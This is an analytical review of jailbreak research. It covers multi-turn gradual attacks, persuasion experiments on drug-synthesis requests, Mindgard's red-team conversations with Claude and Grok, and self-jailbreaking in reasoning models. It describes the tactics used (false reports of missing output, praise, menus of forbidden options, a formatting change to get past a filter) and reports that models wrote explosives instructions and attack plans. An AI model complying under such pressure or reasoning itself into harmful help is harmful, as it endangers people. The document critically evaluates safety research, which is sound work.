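If the problem is too little training on conversations, defences designed for conversations should help. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such defences on its own collection of multi-turn attacks. Without them, the attacks succeeded 62.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. One defence reduced this to 18.1% and the other to 24.0%. Both worked better against hacking requests than against requests for risky medical, legal or financial advice. This explanation predicts the improvement, but the result does not rule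 out the others, since a defence can work without correcting the original cause.

### Whether a conversation only offers more chances

These explanations all assume that the gradual approach does more than give the model extra chances to fail. But Alobaid and colleagues mention a paper in which Yang and others (not the team behind *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*) argue that some multi-turn attacks may work no better than resampling, which means repeating a request until the model happens to answer.

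The earlier calculation for 392 tries has a general form. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an explicit request has a 5% chance of working, twenty such requests, each in a new conversation, have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). A twenty-message conversation that worked 60% of the time would look twelve times as effective as one explicit request, but it would do slightly worse than the twenty separate requests.

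The formula overestimates success when some requests are much easier than others. If a model always answers 5% of requests and never answers the rest, the success rate is 5% whether each request is tried once or twenty times. Real results fall between that case and the formula's figure. In the tests by Song and colleagues, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 68.2% of the time with one attempt and 93.8% with ten. If the attempts had been independent and p had been the same for every attack, the rate with ten would have been more than 99.9%.

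Repetition certainly contributed to the original Crescendo results. Each automated run could produce up to ten replies, not counting refused messages that the program took back, and the run counted as a success if any reply passed. One rival method sent a single long message per run, so even the average success rates compare methods that had unequal numbers of chances. Repeating the runs also narrowed Crescendo's lead. On Gemini Pro, it led the best rival by 40 percentage points in average success rate, but by only 8 when one success in ten runs was enough. On GPT-4, the same change reduced the lead from 16 points to 12.

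However, having more chances cannot explain the Llama 2 result, because the team measured the probability of acceptance for a single reply.

Zhang and colleagues limited how much each attack could try. They first allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model, then cut this to ten, with no fresh starts and at most three retries per turn. The success rates of three of the five methods fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the target, so much of those methods' success came from additional searching. Crescendo's rate hardly changed, going from 24.1% to 24.8% on GPT-5 and moving by no more than about five points on the other three models. Crescendo does not seem to need 50 exchanges, but the stricter test still allowed it ten.

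*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of multi-turn jailbreaks with its own experiments, provides the most direct comparison. It tested the same harmful requests on four models in three ways: asking once, repeating the request with slight rewording after each refusal, and using an automated method called Foot-in-the-Door, which starts with safe related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones. The repeated requests made conversations about as long as the gradual ones.

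| Model | Asked once | Repeated after refusals | Approached gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request added 2 to 6 points. The gradual approach beat repetition by at least 35 points on every model, which is strong evidence that the number of messages alone doesn't explain the result.

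The test is less conclusive about resampling because the repeated requests came in the same conversation as the refusals, which may have made the model more likely to refuse again. On GPT-4o, if each try had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of two tries would succeed about 23% of the time, yet the whole series of repeats reached only 18%. Either the refusals made further refusals more likely, or some requests were much less likely to succeed than others. A proper test of resampling would start a new conversation for each repeat.

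The choice of judge could also explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% according to its own judge, but 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Crescendo's rate on the same model fell much less, from 74.2% to 64.8%. The figures in the table's last column may be too high unless the judge in the review was stricter than Foot-in-the-Door's own.

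Li and colleagues also tested whether the order of the steps matters when their number stays the same. Before the final request, a model received preparatory questions that became steadily more sensitive, stayed mildly sensitive, or came in random order. On Llama 3, the success rates were 82%, 46% and 48% respectively. On Qwen2, they were 100%, 96% and 94%, so all three approaches nearly always worked. The number of chances to succeed can't easily explain the differences on Llama 3, because all three conversations were equally long.

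The size of the steps mattered too, at least on some models. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of spacing out the same total increase in sensitivity, and the final success rates on Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 96%. A model that resists one gradual script may therefore comply with another that reaches the same level of sensitivity at a different pace.

### MultiBreak's comparison of single and multiple turns

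Song and colleagues' collection, also called MultiBreak, contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six messages. They argue that requests which appear harmless as single prompts can become effective attacks when spread over several turns. To test this, they had another program write a single-message attack for each of the harmful goals behind the conversations. With one attempt per attack, the conversations succeeded more often than the single messages, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages had done worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

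The conversations followed fixed scripts and each had one attempt, so nobody could retry a message or adapt it to the model's answers. The advantage in this test therefore did not come from extra tries during the test, but it may have come from tries made earlier. When building the collection, Song and colleagues generated many conversations and generally kept those that succeeded in at least 75% of their trials across several models and judges, so the collection would be expected to do well.

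The single-message attacks also came from a different generator, so the comparison partly reflects differences between the two generators. Another reason the 44.8% figure is probably too high is that it comes from the categories where single messages had performed worst. Some of those low scores will have been bad luck, so almost any second measurement would have been higher.

The judges add more uncertainty. Song and colleagues checked two of them against human ratings. For one DeepSeek model, Llama Guard flagged 60% of the harmless replies as harmful, and the GPT-based judge matched the human ratings only 13% of the time. Agreement was much higher for some other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where Llama Guard matched the human ratings 93% of the time.

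The comparison also didn't send each message of a conversation on its own, so it can't show directly that the messages are ineffective alone but effective in sequence. Wei and colleagues came closer to testing this, using successful conversations from X-Teaming and another automated method. They removed the earliest messages, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. They looked for the smallest number of final messages that worked as well as the full conversation.

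In conversations of three to five turns, roughly the last half of the messages was enough on average. More than half of the successful two-turn conversations worked with the last message alone. In those cases the first message wasn't necessary once the attacker had the right final message, though it may have helped the attacker find it. Wei and colleagues caution that a shortened conversation can succeed by luck, so repeated replays would give more reliable estimates. Their result doesn't contradict the Llama 2 experiment, in which removing the opening turn made a large difference, because only some conversations depend on their early turns.

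Song and colleagues ran a smaller test that avoids some of the problems with their main comparison. Their generators turned 50 new harmful requests from a different collection into conversations, without further training on those requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 8.0% for the original requests and 20.8% for conversations of two to six turns. The rate rose from 8.0% to 14.8% on Qwen3 8B and from 14.0% to 16.8% on the DeepSeek model, where the judges were least reliable. Conversations of seven to ten turns succeeded slightly more often than the shorter ones on Qwen and DeepSeek but less often on Llama, at 14.8%.

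These gains of 3 to 13 points are probably a better measure than the main comparison's 44.8% of how much a prepared script adds to a plain request. They may underestimate what a person can do, because a script can't build on a useful detail in the model's last answer, whereas a Crescendo user does so at every step.

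## Social pressure measured in a controlled experiment

A user can apply social pressure by adding a remark to a request without changing the request itself. Someone might ask the cinema assistant who the murderer is and mention being the director's sister. If the assistant answers, the remark may have helped, or the assistant might have answered anyway. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, published in the scientific journal PNAS in May 2026, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues compared requests with and without such remarks in 126,000 conversations. Most of the team work at Generative AI Labs, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The seven principles of persuasion they tested come from *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is also on the team.

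### How the comparison worked

The team tested GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. All three wrote out some reasoning before answering, and they were smaller and cheaper than their makers' best models at the time. Every conversation included a request for help making one of six regulated substances: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor, which is a chemical used to make other drugs.

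For each principle, the team wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context meant to leave the principle out. They ran each combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

This design can show that the persuasive wording caused a difference. A single tester who flatters Claude and gets restricted content can't know whether the same request would have worked without the flattery. Here the control conversations test that, and 500 repeats reduce the effect of randomness in a model's replies. Each conversation also counted once, so the persuasive prompts didn't get extra attempts, a problem in several of the multi-turn studies.

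Newer models often give partial answers, so the team scored replies as no, partial or full compliance. A refusal counted as no compliance. A reply that named the chemicals but withheld key details, such as quantities or temperatures, counted as partial compliance, and a substantive method with specific figures counted as full compliance. The study's compliance rates seem to include partial answers, since Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, describes them as covering models that complied "in some capacity".

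Another language model judged the conversations. To check its ratings, two people independently rated a random sample of 70 conversations, according to Dolan. The correlation between their ratings and the model's was about 0.73, where 1 is the highest possible value. This is strong agreement, but the sample is small, and the correlation can be high even if the model is consistently more lenient than the people.

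Judging errors matter less for the difference between two conditions than for either rate alone. If the judge's hit rate (TPR) and false-alarm rate (FPR) are the same for both prompts, and the true success rates are α₁ with persuasion and α₀ without it, the expected difference in the reported rates is

(TPR − FPR) × (α₁ − α₀).

A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would therefore shrink a true gap of 19 points to about 16. Its errors could create a gap where none exists only if they were more common in one condition, for example because persuasion changed the style of the replies.

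### The results for each principle

Compliance rose 16 percentage points, from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, slightly overstates the result by saying that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance. The odds (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.55 to 1.05, a factor of 1.93, while the compliance rate rose by a factor of 1.45.

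| Principle | What the persuasive prompt changed | Control | Persuasive | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related question came first | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | The question came from a relative, not a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Other students were said to look for the same thing | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | The question came from a famous scientist, not a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
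| Scarcity | The system seemed about to shut down | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | The user praised the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user had put more effort into a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Each row combines 18,000 conversations, so chance variation in the replies could account for only a point or two of any difference.

Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of the three models and the principles tested, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to one company's training. It does little to show how large the effect is on each model, because with 3,000 conversations on each side of a comparison, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points is enough for significance.

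The effect was far larger in some cases. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 6% of requests about the steroid when they came from a stranger and 66% when they came from a sister. That 60-point rise is nearly three times the average for unity, so the effect must have been much smaller in some other combinations.

### An easier question first

Commitment contributed about a third of the total rise. The other six principles had an average rise of about 12 points, calculated from the rounded figures.

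Like Crescendo, the commitment prompts relied on the foot-in-the-door effect, but they used one easier question instead of many small steps. The user asked how to make a related substance that the model was more willing to discuss, got an answer, and then asked the same question about the regulated one. In the published example, the easier question was also about a steroid, so it was not necessarily harmless.

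This is the clearest result in the study and also the hardest to attribute to a psychological principle. The control had no earlier question, so the two versions differed in length and amount of chemistry as well as in commitment. The first answer may have worked as a template whose format the model repeated for the next substance. It may also have made the conversation look like ordinary studying. Putting an answered question on an unrelated subject before the control request would show how much any earlier exchange helps. Pasting the first answer into the user's message as a textbook extract would show whether it matters that the model wrote it.

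In the example, the model also answers the first question in full. A user whose first question was refused would probably lose much of the advantage.

### Plain questions and strange controls

The control for commitment was the question alone, and it succeeded 47% of the time. Four of the seven persuasive prompts did worse with the same models and substances: compliance was 26% for the prompt that used praise, 31% for the one with a larger favour, 35% for the one with a famous scientist and 45% for the one with a relative.

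These prompts still beat their controls because the controls did so badly. In the controls for authority and unity, a stranger walks up and asks how to make the drug, which may look more suspicious than a plain question. If so, replacing the stranger with a sister may mainly have removed suspicion that the control introduced. The experiment shows that a sister gets more help than a stranger, but it doesn't show that mentioning a sister works better than mentioning nobody.

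Other controls included some of the principle they were supposed to leave out. The control for social proof described the synthesis as a common topic in university courses. In the reciprocity test, both versions offered the model a favour and differed only in the effort behind it. These comparisons may therefore underestimate each principle's full effect.

Across the seven controls, compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. That 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion, and it comes from differences in wording that weren't meant to persuade. The spread was even wider in the team's first study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). There, GPT-4o mini explained how to make the anaesthetic lidocaine in 0.7% of conversations when the user just asked, and in 99.9% when the control prompt opened with a friendly remark about humanity and introduced the request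 as a chemistry question.

Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles. Each principle was tested with only one pair of prompts. Thousands of repeats measure that pair's effect very precisely, but a different pair for the same principle could give a different result. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) found that no strategy was best everywhere, because the effects depended heavily on context.

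A test that used several wordings found a much smaller effect. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on hospital tasks with safe and unsafe options, such as getting a patient's consent or going ahead without it. The prompts added either no pressure or one of six kinds, each in three wordings. Orders from a superior had the largest effect, but raised the rate of unsafe choices only from 14.3% to 16.0%. Adding a short reminder to check or escalate anything unsafe cut the rate under such orders to 9.6%, a larger change than the orders themselves had caused.

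The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the paper also gives an overall rate of 16.6% without the reminder, which is higher than the rate for any of the conditions that make it up. The task was also different, since Omar and colleagues asked models to choose from a list, and an order from a superior differs from a question from a famous scientist. Still, the result suggests that 16 points is not a typical effect of social pressure on language models. Status can matter in other ways. Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports simulated conversations in which AI agents of lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests.

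### Requests from the middle of the range

To choose the six substances, the team started from the US drug schedules and a federal list of regulated chemicals, sorted the candidates by type and tried each one without persuasion. They then drew one substance of each type from those that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, so the six are not a random sample of forbidden requests. Excluding the extremes was sensible because a prompt can't raise a compliance rate that is already 100%, and mild persuasion may have no visible effect on a request that the model always refuses.

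The 51.3% figure covers only requests on which the models were already inconsistent, so it is not a general success rate for persuasion. Among these requests, compliance before persuasion was highest for the precursor and lowest for the opioid and the stimulant, and persuasion raised it in each case. The same prompts might achieve nothing on a request that a model always refuses, such as one for help with a more dangerous weapon.

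Every conversation also ended with an explicit request that named the substance, so the experiment measures how context changes the answer to such a request. None of its conditions is pure open-ended nudging. Commitment comes closest because its first message doesn't mention the substance, but the second makes it clear what the user wants. The results are still relevant to nudging because many real attempts also end with an explicit request. However, the results don't show how often a model would comply if the user never named the restricted content, and that rate could be higher or lower.

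The scoring doesn't measure danger either. A reply needed specific details to count as full compliance, but the details didn't have to be correct. In one example conversation from the 2025 study, GPT-4o mini answers a harmless question about vanillin, the vanilla flavouring, by suggesting making it from caffeine, which makes no chemical sense. Replies about the regulated substances may have contained similar mistakes.

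### GPT-4o mini and the newer models

In the 2025 study, the user asked GPT-4o mini either for a mild insult or for a way to make lidocaine. The team ran each of the 28 combinations of request, persuasion principle and prompt type 1,000 times. GPT-4o mini also judged whether each of its own replies complied, and the team checked a sample by hand. Over the 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%.

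Commitment was again the strongest technique. The model always agreed to use the harsher insult after it had used a gentler one, compared with 18.8% of the time when asked directly. Commitment also raised compliance with the lidocaine request from 0.7% to 100%. Praise had no effect on the lidocaine request, because the control prompt for praise already succeeded almost every time.

The rise of 39 points in 2025 and 16 points in 2026 is not a reliable measure of progress, because the two studies differed in several ways. Meincke and colleagues think that reasoning models are more resistant, but they also point out that the earlier study used a smaller model and an easier request. The scoring changed from two levels to three, and the team chose the new substances from the middle of the range, so the similar starting rates of 33.4% and 35.3% don't mean that the guardrails were equally strong.

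The 2025 paper shows how much such choices matter. When the team tested the same model with three other insults and two other drugs, in 70,000 more conversations, the average rise in compliance fell from 39 points to 28. They also ran a pilot on GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family, using the same seven requests and seven principles. In 12 of the 49 combinations, GPT-4o always complied even without persuasion, and in another 10 it never complied even with it. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

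That 10-point rise, on a model from 2024, is smaller than the average rise for the three newer models, which weakens the idea that susceptibility has simply declined with each generation. Model size, the requests and the prompts may all matter as much as the model's age.

The change in prompts probably made the newer models look less resistant. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that recent models often recognise crude tactics, and that compliance then falls sharply. The team therefore made the persuasion subtler. For instance, they suggested time pressure by including the time of a scheduled restart in a long list of dull technical information. With the blunter prompts of 2025, the newer models might have shown a rise smaller than 16 points, or even a fall. Running both sets of prompts on both generations of models, with the same requests, would separate the effect of the prompts from that of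 the models.

The models' written reasoning gives some direct evidence that they can detect a tactic. In conversations with praise, it sometimes included remarks such as "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and colleagues don't say how often this happened or how many of those conversations ended in a refusal. Those figures would help show whether noticing flattery protects a model or whether the model just remarks on it and then complies. The team ran all three models with reasoning switched on, so the experiment can't show how much the reasoning contributed to their resistance.

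### Where the susceptibility might come from

Meincke and colleagues use "parahuman" for behaviour that resembles human behaviour without implying human experience. They don't know exactly why persuasion works on language models, but they think the most likely cause is two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of human writing. People in that writing often defer to experts, return favours, stick to earlier commitments and treat relatives more kindly than strangers. A mention of an expert therefore makes words of agreement more likely to follow. In the second stage, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce more answers like those the raters prefer. Raters tend to reward polite and cooperative replies, which may also teach the model to give way to social cues.

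The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. One test would be to compare a model before and after the second stage. If the effects of authority and unity were already present before that stage, human writing would be enough to explain them. If they appeared only afterward, the raters' preferences would be the more likely cause.

Meincke and colleagues describe the 2025 effects as about ten times larger than those typical of social science experiments. That is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that models copy people, because a model that only reproduced the average human response to flattery or authority should be about as easy to persuade as a person.

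Some of the cues may also work as information instead of pressure. A chemistry student is more likely than a stranger to have a legitimate reason for asking about a synthesis, so a model that gives the student more help may be making a reasonable judgement from a claim it can't check. This is still a weakness, since anyone can make the claim, but it has a different remedy. Training a model to ignore flattery would not help it decide how much weight to give an unverified reason.

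Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to comply if the user cites a survey of people who think it should, but that citing a survey of AIs has no effect. This favours their own account, because human writing contains far more examples of people following other people than of anyone following a group of AIs. They gave no figures, however, and their 2025 results don't fit the observation perfectly. In that study, the social proof prompt for the insult cited the behaviour of other language models, and GPT-4o mini's compliance rose from 90.4% when few had reportedly agreed to 95.8% when most had.

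## A model that offers what nobody asked for

The persuasion experiment left open whether a model will produce restricted content that no message names. A case much closer to pure nudging comes from Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems. In February 2026, one of its testers talked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about 25 turns, and the model ended by writing step-by-step instructions for an explosive. In Mindgard's *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, published that May, the tester reports never using a forbidden word or directly asking for anything illegal.

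### The conversation with Claude

The tester began by asking about banned words, then claimed that the model could not write a particular obscenity. The model wrote it, and the tester falsely said that the word had not appeared on the screen.

The tester made similar false reports throughout the conversation. The model couldn't see the tester's screen, so it couldn't check them. In its written reasoning, which the app displayed, the model considered whether a filter it didn't know about was removing its words. That was a reasonable guess, since some chatbots have such filters. The false reports also gave the model a reason to write the material again, often at greater length, so they worked much like requests to elaborate, although the tester didn't phrase them as requests.

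Between these reports, the tester praised the model's skill and self-awareness and offered to give it more time. In its displayed reasoning, the model came to describe the tester's requests as "legitimate research".

The tester also let the model choose what to test next. The model replied with menus of options, one of which listed malicious code, weapons, erotica and violence as things it could try to write. The tester picked the option covering malicious code and weapons, and the model wrote brief descriptions of several crimes and a simple program that records keystrokes. When the tester asked for the same option again, the output was more serious and included a crude program that destroys data.

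The tester then suggested that longer output might be more satisfying, claimed again that most of the output was missing, and asked the model to produce as much as it could. The model's text raised the question of whether to go ahead. The tester answered with one word of praise, and the model wrote the explosives instructions.

### How much the tester asked for

No prompt named the explosive, and the model was the first to mention weapons and malicious code. In that sense, the model offered both the list of options and the instructions without being asked for them.

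The tester still asked for a lot. Picking an option from a menu is a request for whatever the option describes, and the tester picked this one twice, then asked for longer output. The tester also supplied the first swear word by telling the model which word was supposedly impossible. Someone who read only the tester's messages would see early on that the tester wanted the model to write things it normally wouldn't, but could not have guessed that the result would be an explosive.

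The tester had also made the model's limits the subject of the conversation, so restricted categories were the obvious things to list when the tester invited suggestions for another test. If a user asks the cinema assistant which questions it has to avoid and then invites it to try one, it may well choose a question about the ending. Mindgard's tester concedes much the same, writing that the model was "not spontaneously volunteering dangerous advice" and that nothing like this happened in an innocent chat about pets.

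That caveat weakens another of the tester's suggestions, that a jailbroken chatbot might lead its user towards illegal material. It could happen, but the user in this conversation was a professional trying to get such material.

The menu still matters because it put the restricted words in the model's messages instead of the user's. A filter that checked only the user's messages would have found little more than a reference to an option. The wording may also have affected the model, as it did in the Llama 2 experiment, where naming the swear word made success much less likely.

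None of this explains why the finished instructions reached the tester. A classifier that checked replies could have recognised instructions for an explosive as harmful without seeing the earlier turns. Either the service the tester used had no such classifier for this subject, or the classifier missed the reply. Something in the service may have reacted, because the panel that normally summarised the model's reasoning refused to do so for the last step.

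### A single conversation without a control

Mindgard describes one successful conversation and doesn't say how many were attempted. The tester would have accepted almost any serious restricted content, which makes success easier than in a test with a fixed list of requests. For the same reason, the method is less useful to someone who wants specific content.

Without a control, nobody can tell which parts of the conversation mattered. Mindgard credits the last step to the single word of praise. But the model had just asked whether to continue, so a plain "yes" might have worked equally well. The false reports may have had more effect than the praise, since praise had one of the smallest effects in the controlled persuasion study. A proper test would repeat the conversation many times, leaving out the praise in some runs and the false reports in others.

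Mindgard calls the explosives instructions precise but doesn't mention any expert check, so it is unclear how dangerous they were.

Even the model's version is uncertain. The first article calls it Sonnet 4.5 throughout. Mindgard's *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning*, published a day later, calls it Sonnet 4.5 in one passage and Sonnet 4.6 in another. The discrepancy may be a typo, but it makes the result harder to reproduce or compare with tests of other versions.

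Mindgard also has a commercial interest in the result. Its article ends by advising businesses to test their AI systems continuously, which is the service it sells. This gives the company more reason to publish a striking success than a series of failures, though it is no reason to doubt that the conversation happened.

Testers with no commercial interest have also got past the guardrails of well-known chatbots. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), its investigators coaxed chatbots into producing detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid in less than half a day. This is evidence that persistent testers can succeed, but weaker evidence that nudging works, because half a day leaves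 time for many approaches, including explicit requests.

### The earlier conversation with Grok

Mindgard had reported a similar result for Grok 4 in March. In *Why did Grok generate bomb recipes* (2026), a tester got the model to reveal much of its system prompt by asking whether any of its rules needed clarification, then invited it to write something it normally wouldn't. Grok listed eight options, most of them criminal, and offered to write whichever one the tester chose.

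The tester let Grok choose for itself, and a filter blocked its answer. The tester then suggested a formatting change that would get the text past the filter. Grok made the change, wrote instructions for a homemade explosive and offered a more powerful version.

The tester had asked Grok to cross its boundaries, which is a request for restricted content of an unspecified kind. Mindgard's comment that "None of this was solicited" is therefore wrong by any ordinary meaning of the word. Grok gave this request as its reason, replying that "you explicitly asked to cross over boundaries". The tester had also compared the exercise to a game with a high score, and Grok used the same comparison when it offered a more powerful explosive. The model volunteered only the list of crimes and the choice of an explosive.

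In the later article about Claude, the tester writes that getting Grok to reveal its system instructions was all it took for Grok to offer other forbidden topics unprompted. This simpler account omits the invitation to cross boundaries and the help with the filter.

Mindgard explains the result as "guardrail collapse", in which breaking one rule weakens all the others. Yang and colleagues found that many models kept giving harmful answers after a first one, which is some independent support for a milder version of this idea. But revealing a system prompt is a much smaller lapse than giving a harmful answer, and Grok was directly invited to break its rules before it took the next step. The obvious control would be to send the same invitation in a new conversation. If Grok broke its rules there as well, revealing the system prompt would not be needed to explain the result.

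Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports a later Mindgard finding that a simple prompt that explicitly requested neither nudity nor gore led Grok to produce images of both. It also reports that the same prompt had worked on ChatGPT. With so few instructions, the model must have supplied much of the content itself. The images may not have broken Grok's rules, because its terms of service warn that some prompts may lead to sexual or violent output.

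### Whether Claude's constitution is to blame

Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. According to passages Mindgard cites, Claude deserves respectful treatment and may insist on dignity. Mindgard argues that these passages made the model vulnerable to displays of respect, and that this risk is needless because the model isn't conscious.

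The conversation doesn't test this claim. The claim also doesn't depend on whether Claude is conscious, since a sentence in a training document could change a model's behaviour either way. A test would compare two versions of the model, one trained with those passages and one without.

Most of the other evidence counts against the claim. Grok gave way in a much shorter conversation, although a different company trains it and the tester used little flattery. In the persuasion study, praise raised compliance on models from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. The tester also reports that in an earlier experiment, disrespect made Claude spiteful and paranoid. The tester's two results with Claude could mean that it is unusually sensitive to how users treat it. But an explanation that covers both respect and disrespect would fit almost any successful conversation, so a controlled comparison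 is even more necessary.

The constitution may still have contributed. Models from all three companies could be susceptible to flattery, and those passages could have made Claude more so. The published conversation isn't enough to rule that out.

Mindgard reports only an automated response from Anthropic. It sent its findings to the company's safety address on 17 April 2026 and got a message about appealing against an account ban. Mindgard pointed out the mistake the same day and later announced that it would publish. By 6 May it had received nothing further, so Anthropic has not explained what went wrong or said whether it changed anything.

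### The school-violence tests

Mindgard wrote its second article about Claude in response to an investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit organisation. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the investigators posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. They used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues.

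Across all ten chatbots, about 75% of responses gave practical help and 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem.

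According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the testers posed as users who signalled an interest in committing violence, and most of the chatbots helped anyway. These were not nudging tests, and they involved nothing like the long preparation in the Claude conversation. For an ordinary user of those products, this finding is more serious than Mindgard's.

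Mindgard set out to raise the number of chatbots that had given advice on school shootings from eight to ten. The tester returned to the conversation in which Claude had already written the explosives instructions, showed it a link to the CNN investigation, and said it was reportedly one of only two chatbots that hadn't given such advice. After "a few rerolls", in which the tester had Claude regenerate its reply, Claude wrote a detailed plan for an attack.

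This time the tester named the subject and presented it as something the model couldn't do. The plan therefore wasn't volunteered content as defined here, although Mindgard again emphasises that nobody explicitly asked for it. The rerolls also gave the model extra chances to fail, and Mindgard doesn't say how many rerolls or other attempts there were.

The tester also reports that Claude said it met less resistance to this subject than to explosives. Mindgard acknowledges that Claude may have hallucinated this. A model's description of its own guardrails is poor evidence of how they work, especially after a tester has spent many turns misleading the model about its own output.

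The tester first built an elaborate jailbreak for Snapchat's chatbot, but later found that one or two messages asking for an example of a very bad answer alongside a good one were enough. Mindgard acknowledges that this was a request for the content. Snap replied within a day that the behaviour "may not be ideal" but was not a direct security vulnerability, and closed the report.

The four text cases therefore differ in how much the model contributed.

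| Case | What the tester supplied | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, explosives | The theme of testing limits, false reports, praise, two choices of the same menu option, and a request for longer output | The menu, the particular explosive and the instructions |
| Grok, explosives | An invitation to cross its boundaries, and help with a filter | The list of options, the choice of an explosive and the instructions |
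| Claude, school violence | The subject, presented as a challenge, and several rerolls | The plan |
| Snapchat's My AI, school violence | A request for a harmful example | The example |

"Ten out of ten" also combines two different measurements. CNN and CCDH measured how often each chatbot helped across a set of scenarios, and Claude did well because it usually refused. Mindgard showed that a skilled tester could get at least one harmful answer out of Claude. A chatbot that refuses most harmful requests is safer for most users than one that helps every time, even if a determined person can eventually get past its guardrails.

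### Whether a model can argue itself out of a refusal

In the Claude conversation, the model attributed a respectable purpose to the tester in its displayed reasoning, after the tester had encouraged that interpretation for many turns. Two studies from October 2025 examined whether models produce such justifications with less encouragement. Both tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and looked for cases in which a model recognised in its reasoning that a request was harmful and then justified answering it.

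Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied publicly downloadable models that had received extra training in reasoning about mathematics, science or programming. They gave each model 313 plainly harmful requests, without any disguise or persuasion, and compared the results with those from the same model before the extra training. Another language model rated the answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe).

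Before the reasoning training, the attack success rate was below 5%. Afterwards it was between 60% and 95%, depending on the model, although the training material had nothing to do with harmful requests. Yong and Bach used a rating of 2 as the threshold for success, so some successes may have been mild. But they applied the same threshold before and after the training, so the threshold can't explain such a large increase.

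Self-justification explains only part of the increase. Yong and Bach had GPT-5 search the written reasoning for sentences in which the model justified complying instead of refusing, for instance by assuming that the user was a security professional or that the question was for a story. Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of the successful attempts contained at least one such sentence. The researchers checked GPT-5 against 250 examples they had labelled by hand. About 94% of GPT-5's flags were correct, and it found 93% of the examples they had marked.

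The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases with a justification, they also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the requests as safe or unsafe, the models were correct 95% to 99% of the time.

A written justification might still be a by-product of a decision the model had already reached. To investigate, Yong and Bach looked for two patterns in the internal activations of their main test model, one associated with compliance and the other with judging a request to be harmful. They measured how strongly each pattern was present at the end of a sentence with the score

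⟨h, v⟩ / ‖V‖,

where h is the model's activations, v is the direction in them that corresponds to the pattern, and ‖V‖ puts the scores from different layers of the model on the same scale.

In 102 hand-checked cases, a justifying sentence raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The researchers then returned to the same point in the reasoning and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained a justification. The new sentences changed the compliance score by only −0.2 and the harmfulness score by 0.1. Because everything before the sentence stayed the same, the difference is good evidence that the justification itself changed the model's internal state.

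That comparison measured internal scores and not final answers, but a second experiment did examine the answers. After a justifying sentence, Yong and Bach added some of the harmfulness pattern back into the activations:

h ← h + αv.

The model refused more often as α, the strength of the change, increased. Without the change, it had given at least an outline of the harmful plan about 90% of the time. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that justifications can affect what a model does, though most of this work used a single small model.

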